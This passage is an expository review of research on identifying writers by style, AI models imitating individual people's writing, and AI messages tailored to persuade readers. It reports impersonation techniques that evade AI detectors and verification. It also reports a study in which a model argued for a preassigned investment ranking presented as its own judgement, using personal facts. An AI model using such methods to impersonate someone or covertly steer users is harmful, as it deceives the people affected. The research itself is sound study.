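Another approach was to translate a text into another language and back. In 2012 this often damaged the meaning more than the style. After translation through German and Japanese, McCarthy's line about the things you put into your head began "You are dead, that there always is set". Wang, Juola and Riddell had better results with newer translation software. Translating through Japanese reduced the accuracy of identifying the writer about as much as imitating McCarthy did, usually without drastically changing the meaning. But the software sometimes kept misspellings such as "optomistic", which could be enough to identify a writer. Using an online translator would also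 be risky for a whistleblower, since an employer or government might be monitoring the connection. AI paraphrasing, later tested as a defence, gave writers a more fluent alternative.

### Expectations at the end of 2024

In late 2024 it was still unclear how well general-purpose language models could recognise an author's style. *AIDBench* (Wen, Guo and Zhang, 2024) tested several models on articles by 13 *Guardian* writers, using the stricter kind of cross-topic test, in which matching by topic gives wrong answers.

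GPT-4 Turbo was the best overall. When half of 200 pairs had the same author, its precision was 74% and its recall 51%. When only a quarter did, its precision fell to 46%, although its recall was about the same. Two other models did worse than random guessing in that version of the test, and another classified almost every pair as having the same author.

GPT-4 Turbo had much higher precision on the other collections, which included emails, blogs and film reviews, but those tests didn't control for topic in the same way. Wen and colleagues thought that language models already threatened the anonymity of systems such as academic peer review, and could become more powerful deanonymisation tools as they improved. The *Guardian* results still gave some reason to doubt that a model could reliably recognise a person from one short text on an unfamiliar subject. Experiments with newer models would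 test this in 2026.

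## Language models that write in one person's style, 2023 to 2026

A writing assistant might imitate Priya's style so she can send its drafts without rewriting them. But it would have to learn her style from old emails about other subjects.

Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *EDITORS Know Your Style! Editing LoRA Subspaces for Stylistic Attribution and Imitation*, put this problem in mathematical terms. In simplified form, let $C(c)$ be the probability that an author wants to say $c$, and let $S(t \mid c)$ be the probability that the author would then say it with the text $t$. The author's past writing reveals only the combination of the two:

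$$T(t) = \sum_c C(c)\,S(t \mid c).$$

A model needs only $S$ to draft an email on a topic Priya chooses. If it learns $T$ instead, it may bring up budgets and launch dates in a birthday message.

### Four ways to give a model someone's style

| Method | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Samples in the prompt | A few of the person's texts | The model has to work out which features matter, and may copy sentences |
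| Written style profile | A few texts to summarise | The summary loses the person's actual wording |
| Retrieval | An archive of past messages to search | Old messages bring old content with them |
| Fine-tuning | Usually much more text, and a way to change the model's weights | The model may memorise passages |

Only fine-tuning changes the model. The other methods add something to the prompt, so an assistant can use them with any language model and switch immediately from one person's style to another's.

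Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026), in *Who Owns the Text?*, tested the simplest method in a writing assistant. Their 176 participants wrote an email without AI, a proposal with generic AI suggestions, and a cover letter with suggestions from an AI writing coach. Suggestions appeared only on request and were at most one sentence long. For half of the participants, the assistant also had a short sample of their earlier writing. That half felt more strongly that the text was their own, by about 0.43 points on a seven-point scale, and the share of AI text in their drafts was about five percentage points higher.

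That gain offset roughly half of the 0.85 to 1 point drop in ownership between the unassisted email and the two assisted tasks. The drop is harder to interpret because people may feel more attached to an email than to a proposal, whether or not they have help writing it. The experiment measured how people felt about the text, which may differ from how closely the text matched their style.

*Explicit Style Extraction for Personalized Long-Form Text Generation* (Patel, Kini and colleagues, 2026) combines retrieval with a written profile. The program searches a person's past texts for the four most relevant to the new task. A language model then fills in a profile with 28 headings, such as hedging, punctuation and ways of closing, and supports each entry with quotations. The model writes a draft from the four texts, then revises the draft twice using both the texts and the profile.

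The test used 8,834 research abstracts, product reviews and Reddit posts, and measured how much the generated wording overlapped with what the person had written. Three models, three kinds of text and three measures of overlap gave 27 comparisons. Using the person's most relevant past texts beat using random ones in all 27. Adding the profile and revisions beat ordinary retrieval in 25, and the average improvement across all 27 was 10.2%.

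But the model did worse with the profile alone than with the full method in all 27 comparisons. A single request to study the samples before drafting, with no written profile, worked almost as well as the full method. A profile therefore seems useful as a checklist for revision but a poor substitute for samples. People also depart from their own profiles. One researcher's profile predicted sentences of 24 words and no first person. An abstract by the researcher that the program hadn't seen averaged 25.5 words a sentence, but it included "we propose".

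### Fine-tuning on one author

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a narrower set of texts. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) compared fine-tuning with prompting. They had 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes and three AI models write passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 acclaimed authors. The same 28 writers and 516 other readers with degrees then compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which.

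When the models had only 20 sample excerpts and a description of the author's style, the trained writers chose the AI passage as the closer imitation about 29% of the time. Chakrabarty and colleagues then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. They cut the books into short excerpts, had a model describe what happened in each one, and trained GPT-4o to write each excerpt from its description. With the fine-tuned models, the trained writers chose the AI passage 74% of the time, and the other readers chose it 80% of the time.

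Fine-tuning also removed the usual signs of AI writing. Pangram, a program that detects AI text, flagged 97% of the passages from prompted models but only 3% of those from fine-tuned ones. The median cost was $81 per author. The fine-tuned passages shared little wording with the authors' originals, so copying probably doesn't explain their success. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports the same reversal in expert readers' preferences, apparently from a very similar experiment.

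These results compare AI with human imitators, so they don't show that readers prefer AI to the original authors. The authors were also famous, and GPT-4o had probably learned something about their styles before the fine-tuning. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) tested prompted models on more than 400 everyday writers and found that the models could partly imitate their news articles and emails but struggled with their blog and forum posts. Neither experiment shows how well a model fine-tuned on Priya's email would do.

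A model fine-tuned on one person's writing may reproduce whole passages from it, or return to the person's favourite subjects. Wang and colleagues designed EDITORS to reduce this:

1. A language model rewrites the author's passages as plain statements that keep the facts but drop the style.
2. The researchers train a small add-on to the main model, called an adapter, on these statements. Since the statements contain little style, the adapter mostly learns content.
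3. They analyse the adapter's weights to find the directions that matter most to it. A direction here is a pattern in the lists of numbers that pass between the network's layers.
4. They remove those directions from the numbers and train a second adapter on the author's real writing. Only the second adapter goes into the finished system.

If $x$ is one of these lists and the columns of $V$ are the content directions, step 4 replaces $x$ with

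$$x' = x - VV^{\top}x.$$

For example, if the list had only two numbers and content lay entirely along the first, (3, 4) would become (0, 4). Wang and colleagues report that the resulting text was closer to the author's style and less often memorised than text from competing methods. They remove only some directions, in only some parts of the network, because style and content overlap and the model still needs information about the topic.

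### TRACE and the style a person uses with each contact

These methods mostly give Priya a single style, but she may be brisk with Sam and careful with Dana. Hong and Li (2026), in *Personalized Language Models for One-to-Many Private Communications*, built a system called TRACE that tries to predict how an author would reply to a particular contact at a particular time. It imitates the way Priya writes to Sam, which may be quite unlike the way Sam writes. TRACE works as follows:

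1. It lists the 40 words that the author uses most often in replies to anyone.
2. It lists 20 words that are typical of the author's replies to this contact, compared with the author's other contacts.
3. It forecasts the style of the next reply from recent changes in the author's replies to this contact.
4. It gives these estimates to a language model, together with the incoming message and up to three relevant past exchanges, and the model writes a draft.
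5. A separate program decides whether to keep the draft, edit it lightly or start again. When the author's real reply arrives, the program learns whether its decision brought the draft closer to it.

In step 2, TRACE takes the difference between a word's rate with this contact and its average rate with the others. It multiplies positive differences by

$$1 + \log\frac{1+m}{1+d},$$

where $m$ is the number of contacts so far and $d$ is the number with whom the author has used the word. Suppose Priya has five contacts. "Cheers" makes up 2% of her words to Sam and averages 0.5% with the others, and she has used it with two people in all. "Thanks" makes up 3% of her words to Sam and averages 1.5% with the others, and she uses it with everyone. Both differences are 1.5 points, but "cheers" scores about 2.5 and "thanks" only 1.5, because fewer contacts receive a "cheers".

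The forecast in step 3 covers 20 features, including length, greetings and question marks. TRACE fits a straight line to the most recent replies, usually three, and combines the line's prediction with the long-term average:

$$\text{forecast} = (1-\omega)\times\text{average} + \omega\times\text{trend}, \qquad \omega = 0.5\,e^{-g/3}.$$

Here $g$ is the time since the last reply, in units of the usual gap between replies to that contact. Suppose Priya's replies to Sam average 40 words but the trend points to 20. Ignoring TRACE's rescaling of each feature, the forecast would be 30 words immediately after a reply. After three usual gaps it would move back toward the average, to about 36, because an older trend is less reliable.

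Hong and Li tested TRACE on 216 emails from eight Enron employees, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6-terra. For each email, TRACE could use only replies that the person had already sent. Hong and Li measured style error as the average squared difference between the draft and the real reply across the 20 features. The error was 0.096 for the model alone, 0.051 when the model also had retrieved exchanges, and 0.043 for TRACE. Retrieval, the simplest part of the system, therefore accounted for about 86% of the improvement. TRACE's drafts shared very little wording with the real replies, scoring 2.7 out of 100 on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap, as expected given that the model couldn't know what the person had decided to say.

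Hong and Li then removed or disabled one part at a time:

| Change to TRACE | Change in style error |
|---|---|
| No list of the author's most common words | +6.7% |
| Typical words taken from a different contact | +0.9% |
| Average of past replies used instead of the forecast | +0.4% |
| Revision decisions made at random | +2.3% |
| No revision | +1.8% |

None of these differences was statistically significant after correction for five comparisons. A plain average of past replies predicted the next reply's features about 4% more accurately than the forecast did. Using the wrong contact's typical words also made little difference, but the drafts still drew on past exchanges with the right contact, which may have already shown the model how the author wrote to that person.

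The experiment was too small to rule out real benefits. With eight people and this statistical test, a component's effect could be significant only if removing it made the drafts worse for all eight. Results also varied considerably by chance. When Hong and Li ran the full system twice with the same settings, they got style errors of 0.0435 and 0.0420, a larger difference than four of the five changes produced. The results support giving a model relevant past exchanges, but they don't show whether tracking each relationship separately also helps.

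### Six models and 100 reviewers

TRACE's style error measures how far a draft is from a real reply, but not whether the draft could pass as the author's work. Gupta and Ishihara set a threshold for passing, using LUAR to measure the cosine distance between Amazon reviews of about 700 words each. Two reviews by the same person were 0.197 apart on average, and two by different people were 0.371 apart. A distance of 0.2648 best separated same-author pairs from different-author pairs, so an imitation passed if it was closer than that to the person's real reviews.

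Gupta and Ishihara selected the 100 most consistent reviewers from 2,144. Each of the six models received three of a person's reviews, about 2,100 words in all, and wrote a new one about a different kind of product. It did this four times per person, twice with brief instructions and twice with more detailed ones, which included an order not to copy. This produced 2,400 reviews. The researchers also counted the generated sentences that matched the samples exactly.

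| Model | Passed, brief instructions | Passed, detailed instructions | Copied sentences, brief | Copied sentences, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 29% | 36% | 743 | 690 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 2% | 3% | 11 | 17 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (xAI) | 3% | 0% | 38 | 2 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 (DeepSeek) | 0% | 0% | 34 | 47 |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 0% | 0% | 2 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | 0% | 0% | 13 | 1 |

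Gemini passed 32.5% of the time overall and the other models between 0% and 2.5%, but Gemini had copied more than three sentences per review. When Gupta and Ishihara compared three of each person's own reviews with the other three, they found only 58 exact matches among all 100 people. Gemini also adapted reviewers' sentences to the new product. One reviewer had complained that "Convincing fitbit to implement it is the hard part", and Gemini replaced "fitbit" with "the developers".

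Gupta and Ishihara concluded that copying largely explained Gemini's lead. That is very likely, although deleting the copied sentences and measuring the distance again would test it more directly. An assistant that reuses Priya's sentences might still be useful to her, but it hasn't learned to write something new the way she would.

A good imitation should still repeat some phrases, however, because people reuse their own, as the Enron lawyer did with "please review and let's discuss". Most of the other models repeated phrases from the samples less than the reviewers repeated themselves, so they may have left out part of each person's style. The instruction not to copy may have made this worse for some models.

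A person was easier to imitate when their own reviews closely resembled one another. The correlation between a person's inconsistency and the imitation's distance from their samples was 0.66 for Gemini, between about 0.37 and 0.51 for four other models, and not significant for DeepSeek. This may be partly arithmetic, because any text tends to be further on average from scattered samples than from tightly clustered ones. People with unusual styles were not reliably easier or harder to imitate.

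Gupta and Ishihara selected only reviewers whose real reviews all fell below the threshold when compared in pairs. Such consistent writers should be easier to imitate, so the models would probably have had lower pass rates with typical reviewers. Some pairs of real reviews by less consistent people would also fail the test, so failing it doesn't prove that someone else wrote a review.

The tests ran in December 2025 and January 2026. Newer models have since appeared, including GPT-5.6-terra, which Hong and Li used, and Claude Opus 5.5, which has imitated Reddit users from a username alone. The pass rates therefore probably understate what current models can do.

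### The model's own style

Most of the models in Gupta and Ishihara's experiment wrote reviews that resembled one another more than they resembled the writing of the people being imitated. A program that used only word frequencies correctly identified whether a human or one of the six models had written a review, and which model, about 87% of the time. Contractions such as "I've" and "don't" were among its most useful clues. Several of them appear twice in the list, probably because some texts had curly apostrophes and others straight ones. If so, the program was partly detecting typography, which is easy to change.

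Sawant (2026), in *PERSONALBENCH*, found a similar pattern with 50 bloggers and 1,000 AI-written posts. The main model, Qwen 3 32B, wrote each post in four ways: with no information about the blogger, with five sample posts, with a written profile, and with samples plus contrasting examples and statistics. Sawant scored the results with LUAR, where a higher score means greater similarity:

| Texts compared with the blogger's real posts | LUAR similarity |
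|---|---|
| Other real posts by the same blogger | 0.756 |
| Real posts by a different blogger | 0.626 |
| AI posts written from five samples | 0.508 |
| AI posts written from a profile | 0.502 |
| AI posts written from samples, contrasts and statistics | 0.494 |
| AI posts with no information about the blogger | 0.484 |

By this measure, a randomly chosen blogger's writing matched the target's better than any of the imitations did. The samples and profiles still had some effect. When Sawant compared AI posts only with one another, LUAR scored a pair imitating the same blogger higher than a pair imitating different bloggers about 92% of the time. The model varied its style from one blogger to another, but within a narrow range of its own.

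The test may partly explain the gap between AI and human posts. The bloggers wrote whatever they liked between 1999 and 2004, while Qwen 3 32B wrote two or three paragraphs from a short summary. Qwen 3 32B is also small enough to run on a laptop. GLM-4 32B, another small model, got closer to the bloggers but still scored below 0.626 with every method.

Editing by hand removes some of the model's style, but not all of it. In Baumler and colleagues' experiment, people edited AI drafts to sound like themselves, and the model had no samples of their writing. Their edits included changing "cozy" to "comfortable", switching to British spelling, and cutting "an amazing spirit, one whose generosity knew no bounds" to "an amazing man". As measured by LUAR, each person's edits moved the text towards their own style more than towards other people's. But the edited texts were still more like other participants'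 edited texts than like the same person's unaided writing. Even so, 58 of the 81 participants said they would prefer to work this way in future when personal style mattered.

### Why tests of imitation disagree

Human readers, embeddings and verification systems can give different results for the same text because they rely on different features. LUAR combines many small habits, including some that few people would notice, and was trained on human writing. Traces of AI style can therefore lower the score of a text that a reader finds convincing. In Baumler and colleagues' experiment, the correlation between LUAR's scores and participants' own judgments of how well a text captured their style was only 0.24. The participants' unaided texts were also written for different tasks, such as an apology instead of wedding vows, so LUAR's scores may understate how closely the edited texts matched their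 style.

The tests also measure different things. Chakrabarty and colleagues asked which of two imitations was closer to an author's style, and an imitation can be the closer one without being good enough to pass as the author's work. An AI detector estimates whether a machine wrote a text, so it could classify a passage as human-written even if the passage sounds nothing like Priya. A verification system's result depends on the threshold its designers set.

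How well verification systems resist imitation depends on the attack. Gupta and Ishihara cite Zeng and Nini, who found that imitations from a prompted GPT-4o failed to get past established systems, and Alperin and colleagues, whose more strategic attacks with openly available models succeeded up to 78% of the time. The first result is a better guide to what a casual attacker could do, and the second to what a determined one could.

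Using another language model as the judge creates further problems. Sawant had a model read each blogger's posts, pick out five traits, and check for them in the AI posts. Posts written from a profile had 54% of the traits, while the bloggers' own posts had only 43%. This is probably because a language model's description of the blogger's style was the source of both the profile and the checklist, so the posts were checked against much the same description they were written from. The checklist was also unstable. When Sawant repeated the process for ten bloggers, the sets of traits had an average overlap of only 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1.

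The instructions for a test can also reveal the person's style to the model. When Sawant's prompts included the opening of the real post, the judge rated 50% of the AI posts as possibly by the blogger, even though the model had no other information about the person. With a neutral summary instead, the figure fell to 22%. Patel and colleagues found a related effect when they gave models the real text while revising drafts. Overlap scores rose sharply for two of the three models, but 57% of one model's abstracts contained a run of eight words from the real abstract that appeared in neither the instructions nor the samples.

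Copying can therefore inflate both embedding and overlap scores, so a test of imitation should also count repeated sentences and compare the total with how often the person repeats themselves. A reader who knows the person well might notice a recycled sentence that would raise the LUAR score, but most readers aren't checking. Gupta and Ishihara point out that a text that fails verification may still deceive someone who isn't looking closely at the style, as is usual in fraud. A familiar sign-off and a plausible request may be enough to convince Sam that an email is from Dana.

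## Experiments with AI that adapts its wording to the reader, 2023 to 2026

A system that can write like Priya can also write like Sam, and it could use Sam's own style in a message meant to persuade him. Whether that would work is a separate question from whether the imitation is accurate. In experiments with chatbots and short messages, researchers have fitted text to four different things:

| What the text fits | What the writer needs to know | How Priya's request might change |
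|---|---|---|
| The reader's own style | How Sam writes | "budget fine, dates tight. may for launch?" |
| The reader's personality | Sam's answers to a questionnaire, or a guess | For a careful, organised person: "A May launch would give us time to check everything." |
| Facts about the reader | Details such as Sam's age, job and family | "With a new baby at home, you probably don't want to work weekends in April." |
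| General norms | Nothing about Sam in particular | "The schedule leaves little margin, so I recommend a launch in May." |

There is only weak evidence that copying a reader's style makes AI text more persuasive or trusted. Some experiments that tailored text to a reader's personality or to personal facts have found effects, but good generic text often does about as well.

### Convergence without instructions

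Chatbots may converge on their users without being told to. Blevins and colleagues tested this on the same radio interviews, everyday dialogues and film scripts they had used to measure human convergence. A language model took over one speaker's part after at least five turns, and the researchers compared its replies with the original ones. They used 16 Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models, half trained only to predict text and half also trained to follow instructions.

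In 44 of 48 combinations of model and collection, the models' replies matched the previous turn better than randomly chosen turns did, averaged over nine categories of function words. The models often converged more than people did. In 62.5% of combinations, their replies were significantly closer in length to the previous turn than the human replies were, and in 79.2% they reused significantly more of its words. Models trained to follow instructions, the kind people normally chat with, generally converged less, although they repeated more names.

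These models were continuing other people's conversations, so they might behave differently as chatbots. *Generative Confidants* (2026), a study of people who turned to AI for emotional support, includes a chatbot conversation in which one participant began a message with "lol thank you" and the reply began "LOL, of course I remember!" If ordinary chatbots already match users' wording, the "adaptive" and "static" chatbots compared in an experiment may differ only slightly.

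### Copying the user's own style

In *The Adaptation Paradox* (Brandt and Wang, 2025), 162 American adults chatted for ten minutes with a companion chatbot called Kagami. About half used a static version with a fixed instruction to be "helpful, friendly, and moderately formal". For the others, a program analysed categories of function words in the user's last five messages before each reply, then turned the results into an instruction such as "Adopt a casual, friendly, and social tone in your response".

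Users of the adaptive version were less satisfied, by 0.35 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*), and found it less personal and less humanlike. They even rated it less adaptive, at 3.74 out of 5 against 4.14 for the static version (*d* = 0.48). The differences in trust and rapport were not statistically significant, and the experiment didn't measure persuasion. Brandt and Wang call the result an "adaptation paradox" and suggest that the chatbot's changes of tone made it seem less like one coherent character.

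The two versions' average LSM scores did not differ significantly, which makes the result less paradoxical. The static version's scores fell as the conversation went on while the adaptive version's held steadier, but users may not have noticed. The difference was probably small partly because the program measured function words but gave the model instructions about tone. A model told to sound casual won't necessarily use "the" as often as the user does. The experiment therefore mainly compared a fixed tone with a changing one, rather than high similarity with low. Brandt and Wang also tested seven outcomes, and after a standard correction for multiple tests, none of the differences in satisfaction, personalisation and humanlikeness would be statistically significant.

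In the same experiment, people who designed a picture of the chatbot reported more rapport than people who chose a ready-made one, but not significantly more than people who had no picture. This modestly supports Brandt and Wang's advice to give users visible control instead of covertly copying them.

Brandt then looked for ways to adapt more smoothly, by replaying the 162 conversations in a simulation. It described each message's style with eight numbers, including informality, sentence length and the share of function words. One way to smooth the changes is to move the chatbot only part of the way towards the user at each turn. In simplified form,

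$$b_t = b_{t-1} + \alpha\,(u_t - b_{t-1}),$$

where $u_t$ is the user's current style, $b_{t-1}$ and $b_t$ are the chatbot's previous and new styles, and $\alpha$ is a fraction between 0 and 1. Another way is to cap the size of each change. Suppose informality runs from 0 to 10, the chatbot starts at 0, Sam stays at 10 and $\alpha$ is 0.3. The chatbot would move to 3 and then to 5.1. With a cap of 2, it would move to 2 and then to 4.

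Combining the two rules raised the similarity between the chatbot's successive replies from 0.542 to 0.878, where 1 means an identical style. It reduced the chatbot's similarity to the user by 17%, and by more in public collections of dialogues. The simulation shows that a chatbot can adapt more steadily. Because nobody rated the simulated conversations, it does not show whether people would like that better or whether unsteadiness had put off the original participants.

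*A Match Made in Language* (2026), a study from Rotterdam, tested style matching in health messages. The researchers worked out the individual writing styles of 191 Dutch participants, aged 13 to 15, from WhatsApp conversations the teenagers had donated. The teenagers then judged 22 pairs of Instagram-style messages, each pair varying one category of language. The evidence on whether they preferred messages closer to their own style was inconclusive. The study found moderate evidence that similarity did not affect how effective the messages seemed to them. They consistently preferred positive messages in simple words.

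The researchers acknowledge that varying one category at a time makes it clear what has changed but keeps the two messages very similar. Matching a teenager's slang, punctuation and sentence length together might have a larger effect, though not necessarily a good one, because someone who writes "lol" to friends may not want to read it in advice about vaping.

Hazel Buckley McMahon's Leiden bachelor's thesis, *Why Are You Arguing With Me?* (2026), tested persuasion directly. Twenty people debated six topics, such as whether 21 should be the legal driving age worldwide, with AI agents that always took the opposite side. One agent was meant to match the participant's style and the other to differ from it. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after each debate.

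On average, the mismatched agent moved people 7.2 points towards its position and the matched agent 5.7 points. The difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.97, where a value below 0.05 usually counts as significant). People trusted the matched agent slightly more, at 3.08 against 2.79 out of 5, but not significantly so. They did find its arguments significantly easier to understand. The mismatched agent's effects varied more. Five people ended up further from its position on average, compared with one for the matched agent.

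Even with more participants, these results would be hard to attribute to style matching. The prompts set target LSM scores of 0.80 for the matched agent and 0.25 for the mismatched one, but the agents scored 0.58 and 0.52. The main difference was that the matched agent repeated about twice as many of the participant's words. Buckley McMahon also gave the mismatched agent a choice of two roles, an analyst who relied on evidence or a formal policy adviser, because it sounded unnatural without one. Some participants may have responded to the agent's apparent expertise rather than its unfamiliar style.

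### Fitting the reader's personality

Personality research usually measures the Big Five traits: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. In seven experiments published in 2024, Matz and colleagues had ChatGPT write messages about products, politics and health to suit people's psychological profiles. Readers found these messages more persuasive than generic ones and in some cases were willing to pay more for the product.

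Later results were less consistent. Xu, Zhou and Zhao (2026), in *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion*, suspected that models were changing the content of messages as well as their style. In their first experiment, 189 Chinese adults compared pairs of GPT-4 messages about smartwatches and flu vaccination, with one message in each pair written for people high in a trait and the other for people low in it. Matching the message to the reader's trait worked in only one of the four combinations of topic and trait, vaccination and conscientiousness. In the smartwatch message for people open to new experiences, GPT-4 called the watch "a timepiece of art" and wrote little about practical uses such as health monitoring and payments.

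In the second experiment, Xu and colleagues told GPT-4 to include the same main features in both versions. Matching then worked in nearly all conditions. In the third experiment, which covered five new topics, it worked in 16 of 18 tests, with effects from 0.27 to 0.68 standard deviations. This is fairly good evidence that style matters to readers when the content stays the same. The main weakness is that people saw both versions side by side and rated how persuasive they seemed. In ordinary life, they would see only one message and might not notice its style.

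Most readers also preferred lively, outgoing wording for a music festival and warm wording for disaster relief, whatever their own personalities. Xu and colleagues call these shared preferences topic stereotypes, and found they were as large as 0.74 standard deviations for the festival.

Such preferences can make personalisation pointless even when an experiment finds a matching effect. Suppose readers compare a quiet and a lively festival message on a scale from 1 (the quiet one is much better) to 11 (the lively one is much better), with 6 in the middle. If extraverts average 9 and introverts average 7, there is a matching effect, because extraverts favour the lively message more strongly than introverts do. But both groups prefer the lively message, so sending introverts the quiet one would work less well than sending everyone the lively one.

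### Using facts about the reader

Salvi and colleagues (2025) had people debate online with either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had demographic information about its opponent, the odds that the opponent would agree with it more afterwards were 81.2% higher than in debates between people. If the chance had been 50% with a human opponent, an increase of that size would make it about 64%:

$$\frac{1.812}{1+1.812} \approx 0.64.$$

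The 81.2% figure comes from a comparison between GPT-4 and human debaters, though *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) describes it as an advantage over a persuader without personal data. GPT-4 differs from human debaters in many other ways, such as how quickly it can produce arguments, so the figure does not measure the effect of personalisation alone.

To isolate the effect of personalisation, researchers have to compare a personalised AI with an otherwise identical one. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) did this for political issues. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hackenburg's team tried three methods: putting information about the user in the model's instructions, fine-tuning the model, and training a system to score possible replies for each user. Personalisation had a small effect compared with other changes, such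 as further training or prompting the model to use different rhetorical strategies. Earlier experiments had found no advantage in targeting political messages at the reader.

In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), charity appeals that fitted the reader's demographic group raised more money than generic ones in one of two studies. Appeals that fitted the wrong group consistently did worse than generic ones. A writer who guesses the reader's age or background could therefore lose more from a wrong guess than they would gain from a right one.

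Rahman, Cowan and Desai tested personal facts and style separately in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, published in September 2026. In their experiment, 240 Americans who had invested in shares ranked three anonymous drug companies as long-term investments, discussed them with GPT-5.4, and ranked them again. GPT-5.4 argued for a ranking that the researchers had assigned in advance, and presented it as its own judgement. For half of the participants, it adapted its style to their Big Five scores by changing features such as reply length, punctuation and hedging. For half of the participants with the adapted style and half of those without it, GPT-5.4 tied its arguments to details such as the person's job, age, income, household and values. The recommendation, evidence and order of argument followed the same rules for everyone.

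When GPT-5.4 used personal facts about people, 59.2% of them changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% of the others. The first group also moved further towards GPT-5.4's ranking on average. They noticed the tailoring and felt more influenced, but they didn't find the AI significantly more trustworthy or more likely to be right.

Matching the AI's writing style to the reader's personality had no reliable effect. More people changed their ranking when the style matched (53.3% against 40.8%), but the difference wasn't significant after correction for multiple tests. Matching the style also didn't bring people's final rankings any closer to the AI's.

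Even the personal facts had a limited effect. They didn't significantly change how likely people said they were to invest in the company the AI recommended, and people only ranked companies rather than buying shares. Still, the experiment is good evidence that personal details can shift a judgement when the underlying information stays the same. It also suggests that Sam's emails might be more useful to a persuader for what they reveal about his life than for their writing style.

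Akbulut and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, studied personalisation over a longer period. They had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot every day for five days. One group's chatbot had summaries of their earlier conversations, another's had a summary of their questionnaire answers, and a third's had neither. Repeated use, rather than personalisation, was the main reason people changed their views of how competent and useful the chatbot was and how close they felt to it. Personalisation did affect how they sought advice and shared information. The experiment measured people's relationship with the chatbot, not whether it could persuade them of a particular position. But its results show that such studies need a group without personalisation, so that researchers don't mistake the effects of familiarity for those of tailoring.

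### Wording that suits most readers

A writer can also use AI to make a message clearer or more professional without knowing anything about the reader. *Large language models can enhance persuasion through linguistic feature alignment* (Shin and Kim, 2024) examines complaints about financial firms sent to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, the share of complaints that a detection program classed as almost certainly AI-written rose from near zero to as much as 5%.

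Firms offered some form of relief for about 44% of these complaints, compared with 37% of those almost certainly written by humans. Shin and Kim's text gives the first figure as 56.3%, but their regression implies 43.7%, so 56.3% seems to be the share that received no relief. People who used ChatGPT may also have differed in other ways, such as how persistently they complained.

Shin and Kim's experiments are better evidence. They had ChatGPT edit 20 real complaints to be clearer, more coherent or more professional while keeping the same content. On a seven-point scale, 210 people rated how likely they would be to offer compensation if they were handling the complaint. The edited complaints averaged 3.52 and the originals 2.78, a difference of 0.39 standard deviations.

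In a second experiment, 400 people who had worked in finance judged complaints mainly on either clarity or professionalism. When ChatGPT edited a complaint for one quality, the edit also helped with readers who were judging the other, because it improved both. Shin and Kim call this "linguistic feature alignment", but the edits helped without being matched to a particular reader. The compensation in both experiments was hypothetical, so a real firm might be harder to persuade.

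Friendliness may be another widely shared preference. In *Mind the Style*, Derner, Kučera and colleagues (2026) had 312 people find an embassy on a map with help from either a warm, encouraging chatbot or a brief, direct one. Users of the friendly chatbot were more satisfied (*d* = 0.36), and 76% of them found the embassy, compared with 62% of those using the direct one. But the friendly chatbot also repeated directions to confused users and mentioned landmarks, so its tone may not explain its success. A separate group of 158 people, who followed written directions without a chatbot, did best.

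### Why the results differ

Some experiments barely changed what they set out to test, most clearly LSM in the Leiden and Kagami experiments. This may also explain part of Rahman and colleagues' result. On a seven-point scale, fitting the style to personality raised people's sense that the AI had adapted its style to them from 4.72 to 5.23. Using personal facts raised their sense that it had tailored its recommendations from 3.39 to 5.57. The experiment therefore tested personal facts much more strongly than style, and a more noticeable change of style might have had more effect.

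Many of the samples were also too small. According to Derner and colleagues, chatbot style typically affects outcomes such as trust and satisfaction by 0.25 to 0.40 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size $d$, a comparison of two equal groups needs roughly

$$n \approx \frac{16}{d^2}$$

people in each. For an effect of 0.3, that is about 178 people per group. Brandt and Wang had about 81 for each version of their chatbot. For an effect of 0.1, which could still matter to someone who sends millions of messages, each group would need about 1,600 people. Buckley McMahon used a more efficient design, in which everyone debated both agents, but 20 people were still far too few to rule out a modest effect.

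Personalisation can also weaken a message by reducing its substance. The artistic smartwatch message left out reasons to buy the watch. Buckley McMahon suggests that the matched agent had less room to make its own arguments because it had to reuse the participant's words. A personalised message may therefore fail even if its style suits the reader.

Finally, trust and persuasion don't always go together. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes experiments in which a chatbot's emotional language or apparent personality changed people's trust and empathy in conversations about charity, without consistently changing their donations. In Buckley McMahon's study, participants who trusted the matched agent more tended to move less towards its position (a correlation of −0.52), though with only 20 people, that could easily change in a larger study. Rahman and colleagues' results suggest that a company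 that asks users only whether they like or trust its chatbot could miss an effect on their decisions.

### What the two theories predicted

Communication accommodation theory predicts that people will usually welcome convergence unless it seems excessive or insincere. Brandt and Wang expected users to prefer the adaptive chatbot for much the same reason, but found the opposite. This doesn't refute the theory, because the adaptive chatbot wasn't clearly more similar to its users, and they didn't think it was. The theory also gives a large role to perceived motives, but neither the Kagami nor the Leiden experiment varied what people believed about why the chatbot wrote as it did. A user who thinks a chatbot is trying to be easy to understand may react differently from one who thinks it is trying to sell something.

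Brandt and Wang use Judee Burgoon's expectancy violations theory to explain their result. They say users expected a consistent character and were disappointed when the chatbot adapted. This is plausible, but they had predicted the opposite result and didn't measure users' expectations beforehand. Their explanation is therefore circular, a problem it shares with language expectancy theory.

Xu and colleagues' third experiment largely avoided this problem because three psychologists agreed beforehand on which personality each topic would bring to mind. Readers preferred the predicted style for all four topics with a stereotype and had no clear preference for the fifth, bottled water, which the psychologists had expected to be neutral. This supports the general idea that readers share expectations about wording, but these expectations were about topics, while language expectancy theory is about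 kinds of speaker. The experiment also didn't test the theory's more distinctive claim, that pleasantly surprising wording persuades people better than wording they expect.

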